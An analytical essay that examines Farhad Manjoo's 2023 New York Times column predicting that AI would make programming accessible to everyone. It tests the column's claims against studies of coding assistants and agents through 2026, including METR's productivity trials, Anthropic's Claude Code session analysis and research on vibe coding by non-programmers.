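# Farhad Manjoo's 2023 column on the end of computer programming

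## What the column said

*It's the End of Computer Programming as We Know It. (And I Feel Fine.)* is an opinion column that Farhad Manjoo published in The New York Times on June 2, 2023. Manjoo argued that artificial intelligence could turn programming from a rare, well-paid occupation into a skill that people in many jobs would easily learn, and that this would be good news for most people. The online headline plays on an R.E.M. song, while the more tentative print headline was "Maybe We Don't Need To Learn to Code." Readers left more than 700 comments, many of them from programmers.

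Manjoo, who uses the pronoun "they", joined the Times as its technology columnist in February 2014. At the end of 2018 they moved to the opinion pages, with a brief to stay "focused on the future", according to the announcement published by Talking Biz News. They left the paper in late 2023, less than six months after the column ran (Ahmed, 2023, *NY Times columnist Manjoo announces departure*). They wrote as an enthusiast who had considered programming for a living for a few weeks in college but had chosen journalism.

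Code here means instructions to a computer in a programming language such as Python, which allows only exact, unambiguous statements. A large language model is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text, including code, and produces text or code in response to requests. The tools Manjoo described were coding assistants that suggested or explained code while a person wrote the program. Manjoo compared them to Gmail's ready-made email replies.

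The coding agents of 2026 take a goal in plain language, then write, run, test and correct the code themselves over many steps. *The end of programming* (Dix, 2026) describes a single developer who directed agents to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in a different language. The agents produced about a million lines in 11 days. Nothing available in June 2023 came close to that, and Manjoo did not claim otherwise.

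The phrase in the headline appeared again in March 2026, when the New York Times Magazine ran Clive Thompson's "Coding After Coders: The End of Computer Programming as We Know It". Thompson's article is a separate work of reporting, about agents. He spoke to more than 70 developers for it, including Willison (2026), who called it an "epic piece".

### From binary to English

The column opens with Manjoo's memory of their father bringing home a Sinclair ZX Spectrum in the early 1980s. It was a cheap home computer with 48 kilobytes of memory and a manual full of short programs to type in. Manjoo loved it but thought there was something "fundamentally backward" about people having to learn computers' "maddeningly precise secret languages". If computers were so smart, why didn't they learn human languages instead?

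The complaint treats precision as a burden that computers impose on the people who use them. Much of the disagreement with Manjoo comes from people who think the task itself requires precision.

Manjoo then recounts the history of programming languages. Processors execute binary numbers, and the first programmers had to think in them. Assembly language gave the processor's instructions short, readable names. Languages like C let people write formulas and loops without naming the processor's internal parts, and Python hides the handling of memory as well. Computer scientists call each of these a layer of abstraction, a way of instructing computers that hides the details of the level below it. At every step, Manjoo writes, programming moved further from the electronics and became more approachable. They then suggest that "A.I. might now be enabling the final layer of abstraction," in which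 a person tells a computer what to do as they would tell another person.

This is the best argument in the column, partly because it does not depend on how good the tools of 2023 were. The trend toward easier languages is real and decades old, but it has misled people before. According to *The compiler was supposed to end programming too* (hrih.si, 2026), IBM announced in 1954 that its new language FORTRAN would virtually eliminate coding and debugging. FORTRAN was a large step up in abstraction, and programming did not go away. By Manjoo's own account, programming grew "from a nerdy hobby into a vocational near-imperative" over the decades in which languages became easier. The number of programmers can grow as languages get easier, so the history alone is not enough to predict what will happen to the occupation.

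The last step also differs in kind from the earlier ones. A compiler, which translates a language like C into processor instructions, applies fixed rules to statements that each have one meaning. An English sentence often has several meanings, and a large language model has to pick one. Manjoo does not discuss this difference.

If this last layer of abstraction lets anyone instruct a computer in ordinary language, Manjoo argues, many more people will program as part of other jobs. Manjoo then turns to the previous decade's advice to learn to code, which Joe Biden gave to coal miners and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, gave to French children. Manjoo writes that it was always "silly" to suppose that programming was safe from the automation it made possible. The column ends with Manjoo's two children, who find coding a bore, which worries Manjoo less than it used to.

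### The evidence in 2023

Manjoo based the claim that AI was "quickly getting smart enough to rival human coders" on AlphaCode, a Google DeepMind system that solves programming contest problems. DeepMind wrote in *Science* that AlphaCode performed at roughly the level of "a novice programmer with a few months to a year of training". The quotation is accurate, but the rating needs some explanation.

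*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, describes the method. For each problem, the system wrote up to a million candidate programs and ran them on the example inputs and outputs in the problem statement, which eliminated about 99 percent. It grouped the remaining programs by how they behaved on further inputs, to avoid submitting near-duplicates, and submitted at most ten. In simulated entries to ten contests from December 2021, each with more than 5,000 participants, it ranked on average in the top 54.3 percent, so slightly more than half of the entrants did better. On a separate set of problems not seen in training, it solved 34.2 percent when allowed a million candidates for each.

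"Novice" understates AlphaCode's performance in one way, since the humans in the comparison were people who enter programming contests for fun, and most adults would score zero. But it also overstates it, because a human novice does not write a million programs and throw nearly all of them away. *A short comment on AlphaCode* compares the procedure to well-trained monkeys typing *Hamlet* and points out that the programs were about 20 lines long. It adds that the number of candidates needed might grow exponentially with length, but grants that nobody had tested this. Li and colleagues had found that steady gains required exponentially more candidates, but also that better models needed far fewer. The second finding was more important for forecasting.

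The contest setting matters more to Manjoo's argument than the ranking does. A contest problem comes with worked examples and a full specification, which states what the program must do precisely enough to tell a right result from a wrong one. AlphaCode's filter could not run without the examples. An office worker who wants a piece of software usually has neither worked examples nor a full specification.

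Manjoo also named AlphaCode, along with OpenAI's Codex, as a tool that had already begun to change how professionals worked. That was probably a slip, since *Programming Is Hard -- Or at Least It Used to Be* (2022) noted six months before the column that outsiders could not use AlphaCode. The statement is true of Codex, the model inside GitHub's assistant Copilot.

Manjoo cited a survey of more than 2,000 users of the Copilot assistant by GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts much of the world's code. A majority felt less frustrated and more fulfilled, and 88 percent said that Copilot made them more productive. This is fairly weak evidence that programmers were "on board". According to VentureBeat's *Study provides insights on GitHub Copilot's impact on developer productivity*, the respondents were mostly professional developers and students who had used Copilot over the previous year. The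 sample therefore leaves out people who never wanted the tool. The productivity figure is also self-reported, so it doesn't show that users produced more.

Manjoo passed over better evidence in the same report, from an experiment that timed developers and had a comparison group. GitHub's *Research* (2022) reports that the company randomly split 95 professional developers into two groups and had them write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took 1 hour 11 minutes on average, and those without it took 2 hours 41 minutes. GitHub put the gain in speed at 55 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 21 to 89 percent. That interval is wide, and the experiment covers only one small, standard task, which GitHub chose.

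Google's figure is smaller than that one and is probably the most solid number in the column. In *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity*, Tabachnyk and Nikolov (2022) compared more than 10,000 Google employees who had an AI completion tool to a control group, over three months of ordinary work in eight programming languages. "Coding iteration time", the time between one build or test of a program and the next, fell by 6 percent. Google reported this at a 90 percent confidence level, which is looser than the usual 95, and later withdrew a separate claim of fewer interruptions, which it could not confirm statistically. Accepted suggestions made up about 3 percent of new code, counted in characters.

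A 6 percent gain from a tool that wrote 3 percent of the code is a useful improvement to an existing job, but it is far from a new kind of programming. Everyone in the GitHub and Google studies could already code, and Manjoo had no data on people who couldn't, the group the column is mostly about. For that group, the column relied on the abstraction argument and two men's forecasts.

### Welsh, Huang and who stood to gain

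Matt Welsh, a former engineer at Google and Apple, published "The End of Programming" in January 2023 in *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the main professional society for computer scientists. *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding*, published later in the same magazine, recalls that Welsh told programmers they were dinosaurs waiting for the meteor. Manjoo quotes Welsh's plainer statement, "Programming will be obsolete," and calls the forecast "perhaps self-serving," since Welsh was running an AI start-up, but not implausible.

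Welsh expects most programs to disappear because trained AI systems will do their work, whereas Manjoo expects programs to multiply because AI will write them for anyone who asks. If a clinic wanted to sort incoming letters by urgency, Welsh would expect the staff to show a model some urgent letters and some routine ones. The model would then do the sorting, and there would be no sorting program for anyone to read. Manjoo would expect the staff to explain their rules in English and an AI to write a program that applies them. Welsh allows for this when someone needs only a "simple" program, but treats as an exception what Manjoo treats as the main case.

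Manjoo and Welsh also read the history differently. Weeks before the column, Welsh (2023) wrote in slides for a talk, *Large language models and the end of programming*, that fifty years of research on programming languages had "done nothing to improve the state of affairs", because humans are bad at writing, maintaining and understanding programs in any language. If that is right, the ever more approachable languages in Manjoo's history made little difference, and AI is a break with them. Manjoo cited Welsh in support of a conclusion that Welsh had reached by nearly opposite reasoning.

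The column's slogan came from Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia. At the Computex trade show in Taipei on May 29, 2023, four days before the column, Huang said that the "digital divide" had closed. "Everyone is a programmer now," Fortune (2023) quoted Huang as saying, "you just have to say something to the computer." Manjoo also reports Huang saying that an AI does not care how people program it. In the fuller quotation that Gizmodo printed, the subject of that sentence is "This computer", and the keynote was partly a sales pitch, since Huang was introducing a new Nvidia supercomputer. The week before, Nvidia had forecast quarterly revenue more than 50 percent above Wall Street's estimates because of demand for AI chips, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI means everyone can now be a programmer, Nvidia chief says* (2023).

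Almost everyone Manjoo relied on had something to sell or a tool to promote. DeepMind graded AlphaCode, GitHub surveyed users of its own product, Google measured its own tool, and Huang and Welsh ran companies that would profit if they were right. Manjoo says who owns GitHub and what Nvidia makes, so a careful reader could infer those interests, but explicitly warns readers only about Welsh. These interests don't show that the numbers are wrong, but Manjoo's June 2023 column offered no independent measurement of what the tools could do.

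### What Manjoo left out

The column does not mention faulty software, although the available sources discussed it. Tabachnyk and Nikolov reported that about 8 percent of their tool's suggestions in the language Go contained errors that would stop the code from compiling, before an automatic checker removed most of them. Security flaws are worse, because a program that has them can still run perfectly well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Competitive Programming AI* (2022) cites earlier work which found that AI-generated code can introduce such flaws. A professional has some chance of noticing them, but the new programmers Manjoo had in mind are much less likely to, because they are assumed to be unable to read code.

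Manjoo expects the world to keep needing people with advanced coding skills but doubts that children need to learn to code. Both could be true for a while. But advanced programmers start as beginners, and beginners learn largely on the routine tasks that AI assistants were beginning to take over. Manjoo doesn't discuss where new experts would come from.

The column also doesn't discuss who controls the tools. Someone who has learned Python keeps that ability whatever any company decides. When people program by asking a model instead, its owner controls their access, the price and how the model behaves. OpenAI owned Codex, Microsoft's GitHub owned Copilot, and Google owned AlphaCode, which it had not let the public use.

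### Four claims to check

Some readers thought Manjoo had hedged so much that the column could not be wrong. One commenter under Slashdot's *NYT: It's the End of Computer Programming As We Know It* (2023) compared the headline with the reassurance to programmers and asked, "Hedging bets much?" Manjoo did not add the hedges in response to criticism. The same hedges appear in two early versions of The New York Times' *It's the End of Computer Programming as We Know It* (2023), which are about two hours apart and differ only in copy edits.

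The hedging is also uneven. Harm to programmers is something that "won't necessarily" happen, while the benefit to everyone else gets a plain "will". Manjoo's time frame is "over the next few years", a phrase that opens the sentence about programming becoming a common skill and fairly covers the rest of the forecast, except that for children they look further ahead, to when their own will be choosing careers. With that in mind, Manjoo made four claims that someone can check:

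1. Plain language will do the work of code. The hedge is that AI "might" be enabling this, though Manjoo also writes, without any hedge, "That future is rapidly becoming the present."
2. People in many fields will program as part of their jobs, without special training. Here the hedge is "could".
3. Programmers will not necessarily suffer, and the world will still need advanced coding skill. "Won't necessarily be terrible" rules out very little. The continuing need for advanced skill is the firmer half, and Manjoo states it flatly.
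4. Children may not need to learn to code. By the time Manjoo's own are looking for work, coding "might be as antiquated as my first PC", and learning it "might still be" worthwhile, "if only as an intellectual exercise".

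## Can plain English replace code?

Most of the programmers who discussed the column on Slashdot, a technology news site, thought Manjoo was wrong. The thread drew 224 comments, and the column drew at least 700 more at the Times. One Slashdot reader was doubtful, saying the end of programming would arrive "along with the paperless office and the year of Linux on the desktop". A few welcomed the idea, including one who hoped AI could translate the software of obsolete car and military computers so the machines would keep running. Others asked how people who can't read code would check it, or where experts would come from once the junior jobs were gone.

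Four objections directly concern whether plain English can replace code. Computer scientists had made most of them before, and had usually argued them better.

### English is too imprecise

One Slashdot reader commented that a program written in normal English "would read like a legal document". The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made a deeper version of this objection in the late 1970s, in *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"*. He began by describing people who resent the care that programming demands and blame the machine for it, which is close to Manjoo's complaint.

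Dijkstra replied that exact notation helps the person who uses it. Mathematics got stuck for centuries while mathematicians argued in words, and symbols later let schoolchildren do what had once taken a genius. Following the few rules of a formal notation excludes a lot of nonsense that sounds fine in Dutch or English. He also guessed that people who could only talk to computers in their native language would slowly build a formal language out of it.

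The request "Calculate 5 percent interest on $10,000 over 10 years" fits four different calculations. With simple interest, the answer is $5,000. If the bank adds the interest to the balance every year, the answer is $6,288.95, and if it does so every month, $6,470.09. If the $10,000 is a loan that the borrower repays in equal monthly instalments, the interest is only about $2,728. Code has to specify one of these calculations. The Python expression `10000 * 0.05 * 10` gives simple interest, and `10000 * 1.05**10 - 10000` gives yearly compounding. An AI given only the English sentence has to guess which calculation the user wants, or ask.

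The best reply to the objection that English is too ambiguous is that programmers have always worked from ambiguous requests. Customers tell a programmer roughly what they want, and the programmer fills some gaps from experience and asks about the others. So ambiguity doesn't make it impossible to get software from plain English, but the result depends on whether an AI fills the gaps as well as a good programmer would, and whether anyone notices when it doesn't.

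In 2023 the usual tool gave one answer and left the checking to the user. A coding agent works in rounds, and for the interest request they might go like this:

1. The agent proposes a plan, such as "compound yearly and round to the cent", which the user can correct before any code exists.
2. It writes the code, along with tests. A test is a short program that runs the code on a known input and compares the result with the expected one.
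3. It runs the tests and changes the code until they pass.
4. The user tries the program and asks for changes in English, such as "our bank compounds monthly".

The third step makes agents better suited to programming than to most other work. "I feel like programmers have it easy," Willison, who blogs about coding with AI, told Clive Thompson for the Times Magazine article. Lawyers have no automatic way to check a brief for invented cases.

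Tests would catch an agent that wrote 5 where it needed 0.05, or that counted nine years instead of ten, but not a wrong choice in the plan. An agent that wrongly assumed yearly compounding would also write a test that checks for $6,288.95. The code would pass, and the answer would be $181.14 too low. Bertrand Meyer (2025), in *AI for software engineering*, calls the evidence from tests "partial hints" and would rather have mathematical proofs that a program meets its specification. But a proof can miss the same mistake, since the specification itself may be wrong. To find it, someone has to know how the bank compounds interest or compare the result with a real statement.

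Ambiguous prose can mislead experts too. The engineer Marc Brooker (2025) describes a common bug in programs that implement Paxos, a method for getting several computers to agree on a value. The bug comes from an ambiguity in the prose of the paper explaining Paxos. Brooker calls ambiguity "a real problem" but still expects natural language to form the core of future programming languages.

Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in our native tongues would be as hard to use as to make. He was wrong that they would be hard to use, but right that someone still has to supply precise details, such as "monthly." With an agent, the user can supply them in English, a little at a time.

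### The hard part is deciding what to build

A highly rated comment on Slashdot held that the hardest part of programming, at times, is turning what customers ask for into what they want. Frederick Brooks gave the classic statement of this view in the 1980s. In *No Silver Bullet*, he divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. Working out the concepts and how they fit together is essential, while expressing them in a programming language is accidental. Better languages help only with the accidental part, and Brooks thought the hard thing was "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

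A tool that removes one part of the work can make programmers ten times as productive only if that part was at least nine-tenths of the total. Meyer puts coding at 10 to 20 percent of the cost of a typical professional project, and Dubach (2026) puts it at 25 to 35 percent of the software development cycle. If coding takes 30 percent of the time, doubling its speed saves 15 percent of the total, and making it instant saves only 30 percent.

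Meyer adds that customers can give vague requirements because programmers apply common sense. He scorns the promise that people will "just" state what they need, because stating it is among the hardest parts of the job.

I think the arithmetic is sound, but it assumes that faster coding leaves the rest of the work unchanged. As one Slashdot reader pointed out in 2023, if an AI can produce code instantly, customers can try the result, change their request and try again.

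Brooks would probably have agreed. *No Silver Bullet* (2016), a blog summary of his essay, quotes his view that a software builder's most important job is the "iterative extraction and refinement of the product requirements". Each iteration takes less work when code is easier to produce. Haldar, in *Dijkstra would’ve (incorrectly) HATED vibe-coding*, goes further and argues that many business and social media apps have no clear notion of correctness until people build, test and release them. This approach works well when users can see that a result is wrong, but badly when an error is hard to spot, such as an incorrect but plausible interest payment.

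By 2026, programmers who used agents every day were still making Brooks's point. In *Will AI Bring 'the End of Computer Programming As We Know It'?*, a Slashdot thread about Thompson's article, one reader called the idea of building software in a six-minute conversation "nonsense". The reader wrote that a complex system that people can maintain still takes days or weeks of planning, although trying out designs is faster than ever. Of the four objections, this one has held up best. But even if building software stays hard, people may not need to write the code by hand.

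### Language models only recombine old code

Four months before the column, Daniel Yellin argued in *The Premature Obituary of Programming* (2023) that deep learning would not replace human programmers. Soon after the column appeared, Meyer named the Times in *AI Does Not Help Programmers* as one of those pronouncing programming dead. He wrote that modern AI produces "programs inferred from many earlier programs it has seen", which look correct but are not guaranteed to be.

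Meyer had tried it, giving ChatGPT, running GPT-4, a faulty version of binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. ChatGPT explained the fault well but offered a replacement with a different bug. When Meyer pointed that out, it apologized and produced another version, which he did not bother to check. He compared ChatGPT to a cocky graduate student, well read and polite but sloppy. He also granted that people who knew almost nothing about programming had obtained useful prototypes, and said he would be interested to be proven wrong.

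Slashdot readers often made the cruder claim that AI could output only what it had seen before. One challenged it to write a bubble sort, a textbook sorting method, in BASIC. Two others posted ChatGPT's attempts. A fourth replied that these proved nothing, because the web is full of such programs and professionals are paid to write new ones.

That reply is fair about bubble sort, but the general claim was already too strong in 2023. AlphaCode had solved contest problems it had not seen in training. Human programmers also build new programs mostly out of familiar parts, and a new combination can be what the customer needs. By 2026 developers were using agents on problems in their own projects that had no finished answer to copy, and AI systems were finding algorithms that nobody had published.

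Meyer's narrower point about guarantees is harder to dismiss. In 2025 he described "hallucination loops", in which a plausible early suggestion misleads a programmer and each further request makes things worse. Agents that run tests catch many such errors, so a model that is unreliable on the first attempt can still deliver working code. But tests don't provide the guarantee Meyer wants.

### Programming keeps getting more complex

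Manjoo wrote that coding had been "on a path toward increasing simplicity". One Slashdot reader with a 35-year career disagreed. They had started with desktop programs on a single server with a 30-megabyte disk, and now worked with several frameworks, a remote database and many libraries by other people that changed constantly. The reader said the applications were much better but no simpler to write.

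Another reader answered that the program of 30 years ago is much easier to write today. Both readers are right, because a fixed task gets easier and programmers then take on harder ones. Manjoo's forecast about ordinary workers depends only on tasks getting easier, since most of these workers want something small. For professionals, the move to harder tasks matters more, and it helps explain why FORTRAN and its successors did not end the occupation.

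Larger programs are also more likely to contain errors. Meyer repeats a calculation by Dijkstra: if each part of a program has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, and the parts are independent, a program with 1,000 parts has only a 37 percent chance of being correct. With 5,000 parts, the chance is below 1 percent. This is a good argument against trusting a large untested program, but a weaker one against agents that test and repair their work. Human programmers also make mistakes, and they have built far larger systems.

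The million-line rewrite of Bun shows that size alone no longer stops agents. But the job was unusually easy to specify for its size, because the old program showed what the new one had to do. For large changes with no earlier program to match, the best evidence comes from Google. According to Thompson's article, AI made some simple work there tens of times faster but sped up major changes much less.

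### How professionals work in 2026

Thompson found that many Silicon Valley programmers were "now barely programming". They told agents what they wanted, looked at the results and asked for changes. In the passages that Slashdot reprinted, he compares the new coder to an architect rather than a construction worker, and calls the work "more judging than creating". The veteran programmer Kent Beck told him that language models had got him programming again, and that their unpredictability was addictive, like a slot machine's.

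AI wrote close to 100 percent of the code at the start-ups whose founders Thompson interviewed, but not quite half at Google. Google estimated that its more than 100,000 developers worked 10 percent faster overall with AI. A start-up usually begins with an empty project, while Google has to fit each change into a huge body of existing software.

The Google figures also show that the share of code AI writes is a poor measure of productivity. If AI writes half the code and work goes 10 percent faster, most of the time must go to tasks other than writing code, as Brooks would have predicted. The same caution applies to Anthropic, which sells the Claude models. "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September..." (Infobae, October 2026) takes its figure from the company's securities filing. AI companies are also unusually early adopters. METR (2026) cites a figure that Anthropic's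 agent Claude Code wrote only about 4 percent of the commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub in February 2026, though this excludes all other AI tools.

By 2026, professional programmers were using plain English to request much of the code they would once have typed. Many still read the code, and they knew what to ask for from years of experience.

### Were programmers "on board"?

Manjoo wrote that programmers "seem to be on board with how A.I. is changing their jobs". His main evidence was that Copilot users had told GitHub they felt more productive. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, later showed why such answers need checking.

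In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. Dubach notes that the developers believed AI had made them 20 percent faster.

This result is still widely quoted, but it describes the tools of early 2025. METR began a second trial that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial now took 18 percent less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4 percent less, though both confidence intervals include zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed the trial and estimated a speedup of 6 percent overall, and 12 percent on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial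 time.

The true gains were probably larger. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants also held back some tasks for that reason. One avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, and such tasks would have raised the average. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably led more developers to refuse.

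METR's later work suggests bigger gains but doesn't settle their size. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times (METR, 2026). People may use AI for less important tasks that it does quickly, such as building a dashboard they didn't need. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 result, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

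METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment from November 2026 that did not rely on self-reports. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training an AI model run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times from the newer model alone. The pilot tested only one task and had no group working without AI.

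By 2026, many programmers apparently depended on AI tools they didn't fully trust. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its 2025 survey that favorable views of AI tools had fallen from 70 to 60 percent, according to Dubach. Some 46 percent did not trust the output, and 66 percent named answers that were "almost right but not quite" as their top frustration. Yet within months METR was struggling to find developers who would give up the tools for half their tasks. One developer compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

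Manjoo's remark therefore had little support in 2023 but was closer to the truth three years later. Thompson was surprised that so many developers were happy to stop writing code by hand. Those who avoided AI seemed to be an intense minority, with objections including its energy use and the training of models on copyrighted work. Some newer developers said they could feel their skills weakening.

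An Apple engineer told Thompson that coding by hand can be "fun and fulfilling and engaging", and that having a computer do it takes that away. The engineer asked to remain anonymous to avoid trouble for criticizing Apple's embrace of AI. Willison took this as a sign that company politics may be keeping an unknown number of other critics quiet.

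## Can people who never learned to code now make software?

The professionals who switched from typing code to giving instructions in plain English already knew how to program, but the column's main promise was about everyone else. Manjoo wrote that the change would be "great for the rest of us".

The column says little about why easier programming would be so valuable to people who never learned to code. One reason is that most workplaces have small, odd chores that no software company caters to and that don't justify hiring a programmer. A tool that saves one person ten minutes a week saves less than nine hours a year, which is worth having if the tool takes an afternoon to make. The person with the chore also knows better than an outside programmer what the tool should do, so deciding what to build, which Brooks considered the hard part, gets easier.

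The main objection appeared on Slashdot two days after the column. One reader argued that a trained programmer would have to both find and fix the faults in an AI's program, because a user who can't write code "can't imagine reasonable test cases for it".

Part of testing is knowing the right answer, which doesn't require knowing how to code. A bank clerk who has never seen Python could catch a savings calculator that compounds yearly instead of monthly, because the clerk has domain expertise, or knowledge of the problem the software has to solve. But testing also requires knowing where programs tend to break. A file may be empty, two people may save at the same moment, or a stranger may change a number in a web address to open someone else's account. Programmers learn to expect such things, and the clerk has no particular reason to think of them. So the Slashdot reader was wrong about knowing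 the right answer but largely right about knowing where programs break.

Making software without looking at the code has usually been called vibe coding since February 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined the term for a way of working in which developers "forget that the code even exists". *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026) defines it as describing what you want in ordinary language and judging the result by running the code rather than reading it. People who can't read code have to work this way, but professionals can choose, and many choose not to. In *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), the researchers watched 13 developers, 9 of whom reviewed every change.

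### A print shop and a school

Clive Thompson's Times Magazine article describes Maxime Cuisy, a print shop manager in Paris who doesn't know how to code. He used AI to build a working image-processing tool in a day, though he can't read its code.

Cuisy knew what his shop needed done to an image, and he could see whether the output was good enough. The AI wrote the code and made many small decisions that Cuisy may never have known about, such as what to do with a damaged file.

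This is close to an ideal case for someone who can't program, because mistakes in images are often visible. If a picture came out cropped or too dark, Cuisy could describe the problem and ask the AI to fix it. But if the tool lowered the resolution of only very large files, without warning, he might test it on a dozen ordinary images, find nothing wrong, and first hear of the problem from a customer with a blurry poster. Even then he would have to work out that the tool was to blame. A spoiled poster is cheap to replace, but a payroll tool that made mistakes only in unusual cases could underpay a few people for months.

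*Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a woman who studied educational management in Bucharest and had no background in software. She made an app for managing school trips, a problem that she and her colleagues had at work. The AI made significant mistakes, and she had to test the app and get them corrected. The paper concludes that almost anybody can do this, but one person's experience is not enough to show that. She had also prepared more than most people would, though she had much less training than a programmer gets. She had completed an online course in Google's AI tools and made more than 20 smaller projects, and she wrote a specification before building the app.

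### What Anthropic found

Cases like these show that it can be done, but not how often it works. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with its agent Claude Code, by about 235,000 people, between October 2025 and April 2026. No researcher read the transcripts. A Claude model read each one and made several judgments about it:

- **Occupation.** The model looked at clues such as file names, the documents a person mentioned and their vocabulary. Its instructions said not to treat coding itself as a sign of a coding job, so a lawyer who built a script to check contracts counted as a lawyer. It could infer an occupation in about 70 percent of sessions.
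- **Expertise.** The model rated the user from novice to expert at the task in hand. It considered how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to check, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them.
- **Success.** The model decided whether the person had achieved what they set out to do. "Verified" success also required at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved code that matched the request, or the user confirming that it worked.

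Another classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and who made them. On average, people made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counted as finished. They made only 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as what code to write and which files to change. Cuisy's day of work probably looked similar, though he could hardly have made even 20 percent of the decisions about code.

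The success rates differed much more by expertise than by occupation:

| Sessions | Verified success | At least partial success |
|---|---|---|
| Software occupations, sessions that produced code | 34% | 89% |
| Other occupations, sessions that produced code | 29% | 88% |
| Users rated novice | 15% | 77% |
| Users rated intermediate or higher | 28–33% | 91–92% |

Many sessions left no hard evidence of success or failure, so a rate of 29 percent doesn't mean that the other 71 percent failed. Comparisons between groups are more informative. People outside software did nearly as well as people in it, and managers did slightly better, although Anthropic suspects that managers may just be more likely to say when they are satisfied. Novices did much worse, especially once something had gone wrong. They abandoned 19 percent of their troubled sessions without producing any code, compared with 5 to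 7 percent for everyone else. Most of the benefit of expertise came from reaching basic competence, and experts did only modestly better.

Anthropic concludes that success depends on how well people understand their problem, not on whether they trained as coders. That would support Manjoo's forecast, but the data don't quite support the conclusion, because people in "other occupations" may know how to code. Scientists were one of the largest groups outside software, and many scientists write code every week. Some of the managers may be former engineers. The study did not measure how well anyone could program, so it has no success rate for people like Cuisy.

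The expertise rating also mixes domain expertise with technical knowledge, so the gap between novices and everyone else could come from either. Anthropic's example of a beginner is a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust, and its sample expert session shows deep knowledge of the code. Its other example of an expert is an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce. The model also rated expertise and success from the same transcript, so a person may have looked more expert because the session went smoothly. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind, value and subject, but this doesn't remove the problem.

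The findings are also limited because Anthropic was studying its own product. Its users had chosen to try a coding agent, so they were probably more technical or more motivated than most office workers. The company could not see whether anyone used the software afterward. The evidence of success also includes passing tests, which the Slashdot reader doubted that non-programmers could judge.

Thorgeirsson (2026), in *Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency*, measured coding knowledge directly, testing 100 students in higher education on computer science, writing and general cognitive skills. The students then did vibe coding tasks in which they could not edit the code. Writing skill predicted success, as Manjoo might have hoped, but so did achievement in computer science, even after controlling for general cognitive skills. The students worked on tasks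 that experts had picked, while Claude Code's users mostly brought their own problems, which they had a better chance of understanding. Knowing some computer science seems to help even people who don't edit the code, though the study doesn't show that people without that knowledge can't succeed.

### Why beginners gained nothing in an earlier study

*Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) seems to support the opposite conclusion from Anthropic's study. Daniotti and colleagues trained a program to recognize AI-written code and ran it on more than 30 million contributions to Python projects by about 160,000 developers on GitHub. By the end of 2024, AI was writing an estimated 29 percent of new Python functions (self-contained blocks of code) in the United States.

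They then compared each American developer's output with the same person's output at other times. Going from using no AI to using it for 29 percent of code was associated with a 3.6 percent rise in contributions. Experienced developers accounted for the entire rise, with a gain of 6.2 percent. Early-career developers used AI for 37 percent of their code, compared with 27 percent for the most experienced, but showed no statistically significant gain. "Beginners hardly benefit at all," Daniotti said in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*.

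The two studies are compatible, mostly because they cover different people. The beginners on GitHub could already program at least a little, so their output could rise by some percentage. Someone like Cuisy had no output before AI, so a single useful tool is a big change for him, and he wouldn't be in the GitHub data. Daniotti and colleagues also counted contributions to open-source projects, while Anthropic asked whether people got what they wanted. More contributions don't necessarily mean better software, and the *Science* study did not measure quality.

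The tools had changed as well. The GitHub data end in 2024, when a person usually had to take the AI's suggestion, spot any mistakes and fit it into the rest of the program. Daniotti and colleagues suggest that experienced developers notice mistakes more quickly, which would explain much of their advantage. A coding agent does more of the fitting and testing itself. This plausibly made coding experience less important between 2024 and 2026, but neither study tested that. Finding out would require measuring the effect of experience in the same way with both generations of tools.

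### Who checks the code?

If experience helps people notice mistakes, those without it should have the most trouble when something breaks. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code: 54 non-developers, 54 novices who had done some tutorials or small projects, and 54 professionals.

All three groups agreed that AI-written code was useful for prototypes but often flawed, and that it could look right while behaving wrongly. But about 45 percent of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, while the only people who said they never did were non-developers. When there was an error, non-developers were also more likely than professionals to ask the AI to try again instead of looking for the cause. The typical non-developer agreed with the statement "Sometimes I give up on debugging because I can't understand the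 AI's code." The typical novice was neutral, and the typical professional disagreed.

Once Fawzy and colleagues controlled for hours of vibe coding, hours of coding without AI and how long people had used the tools, the group labels no longer predicted these differences. People who spent more time coding without AI checked more often. This suggests that practice matters more than job title, but it is little comfort to people who can't code, since nearly half of the non-developers never coded without AI.

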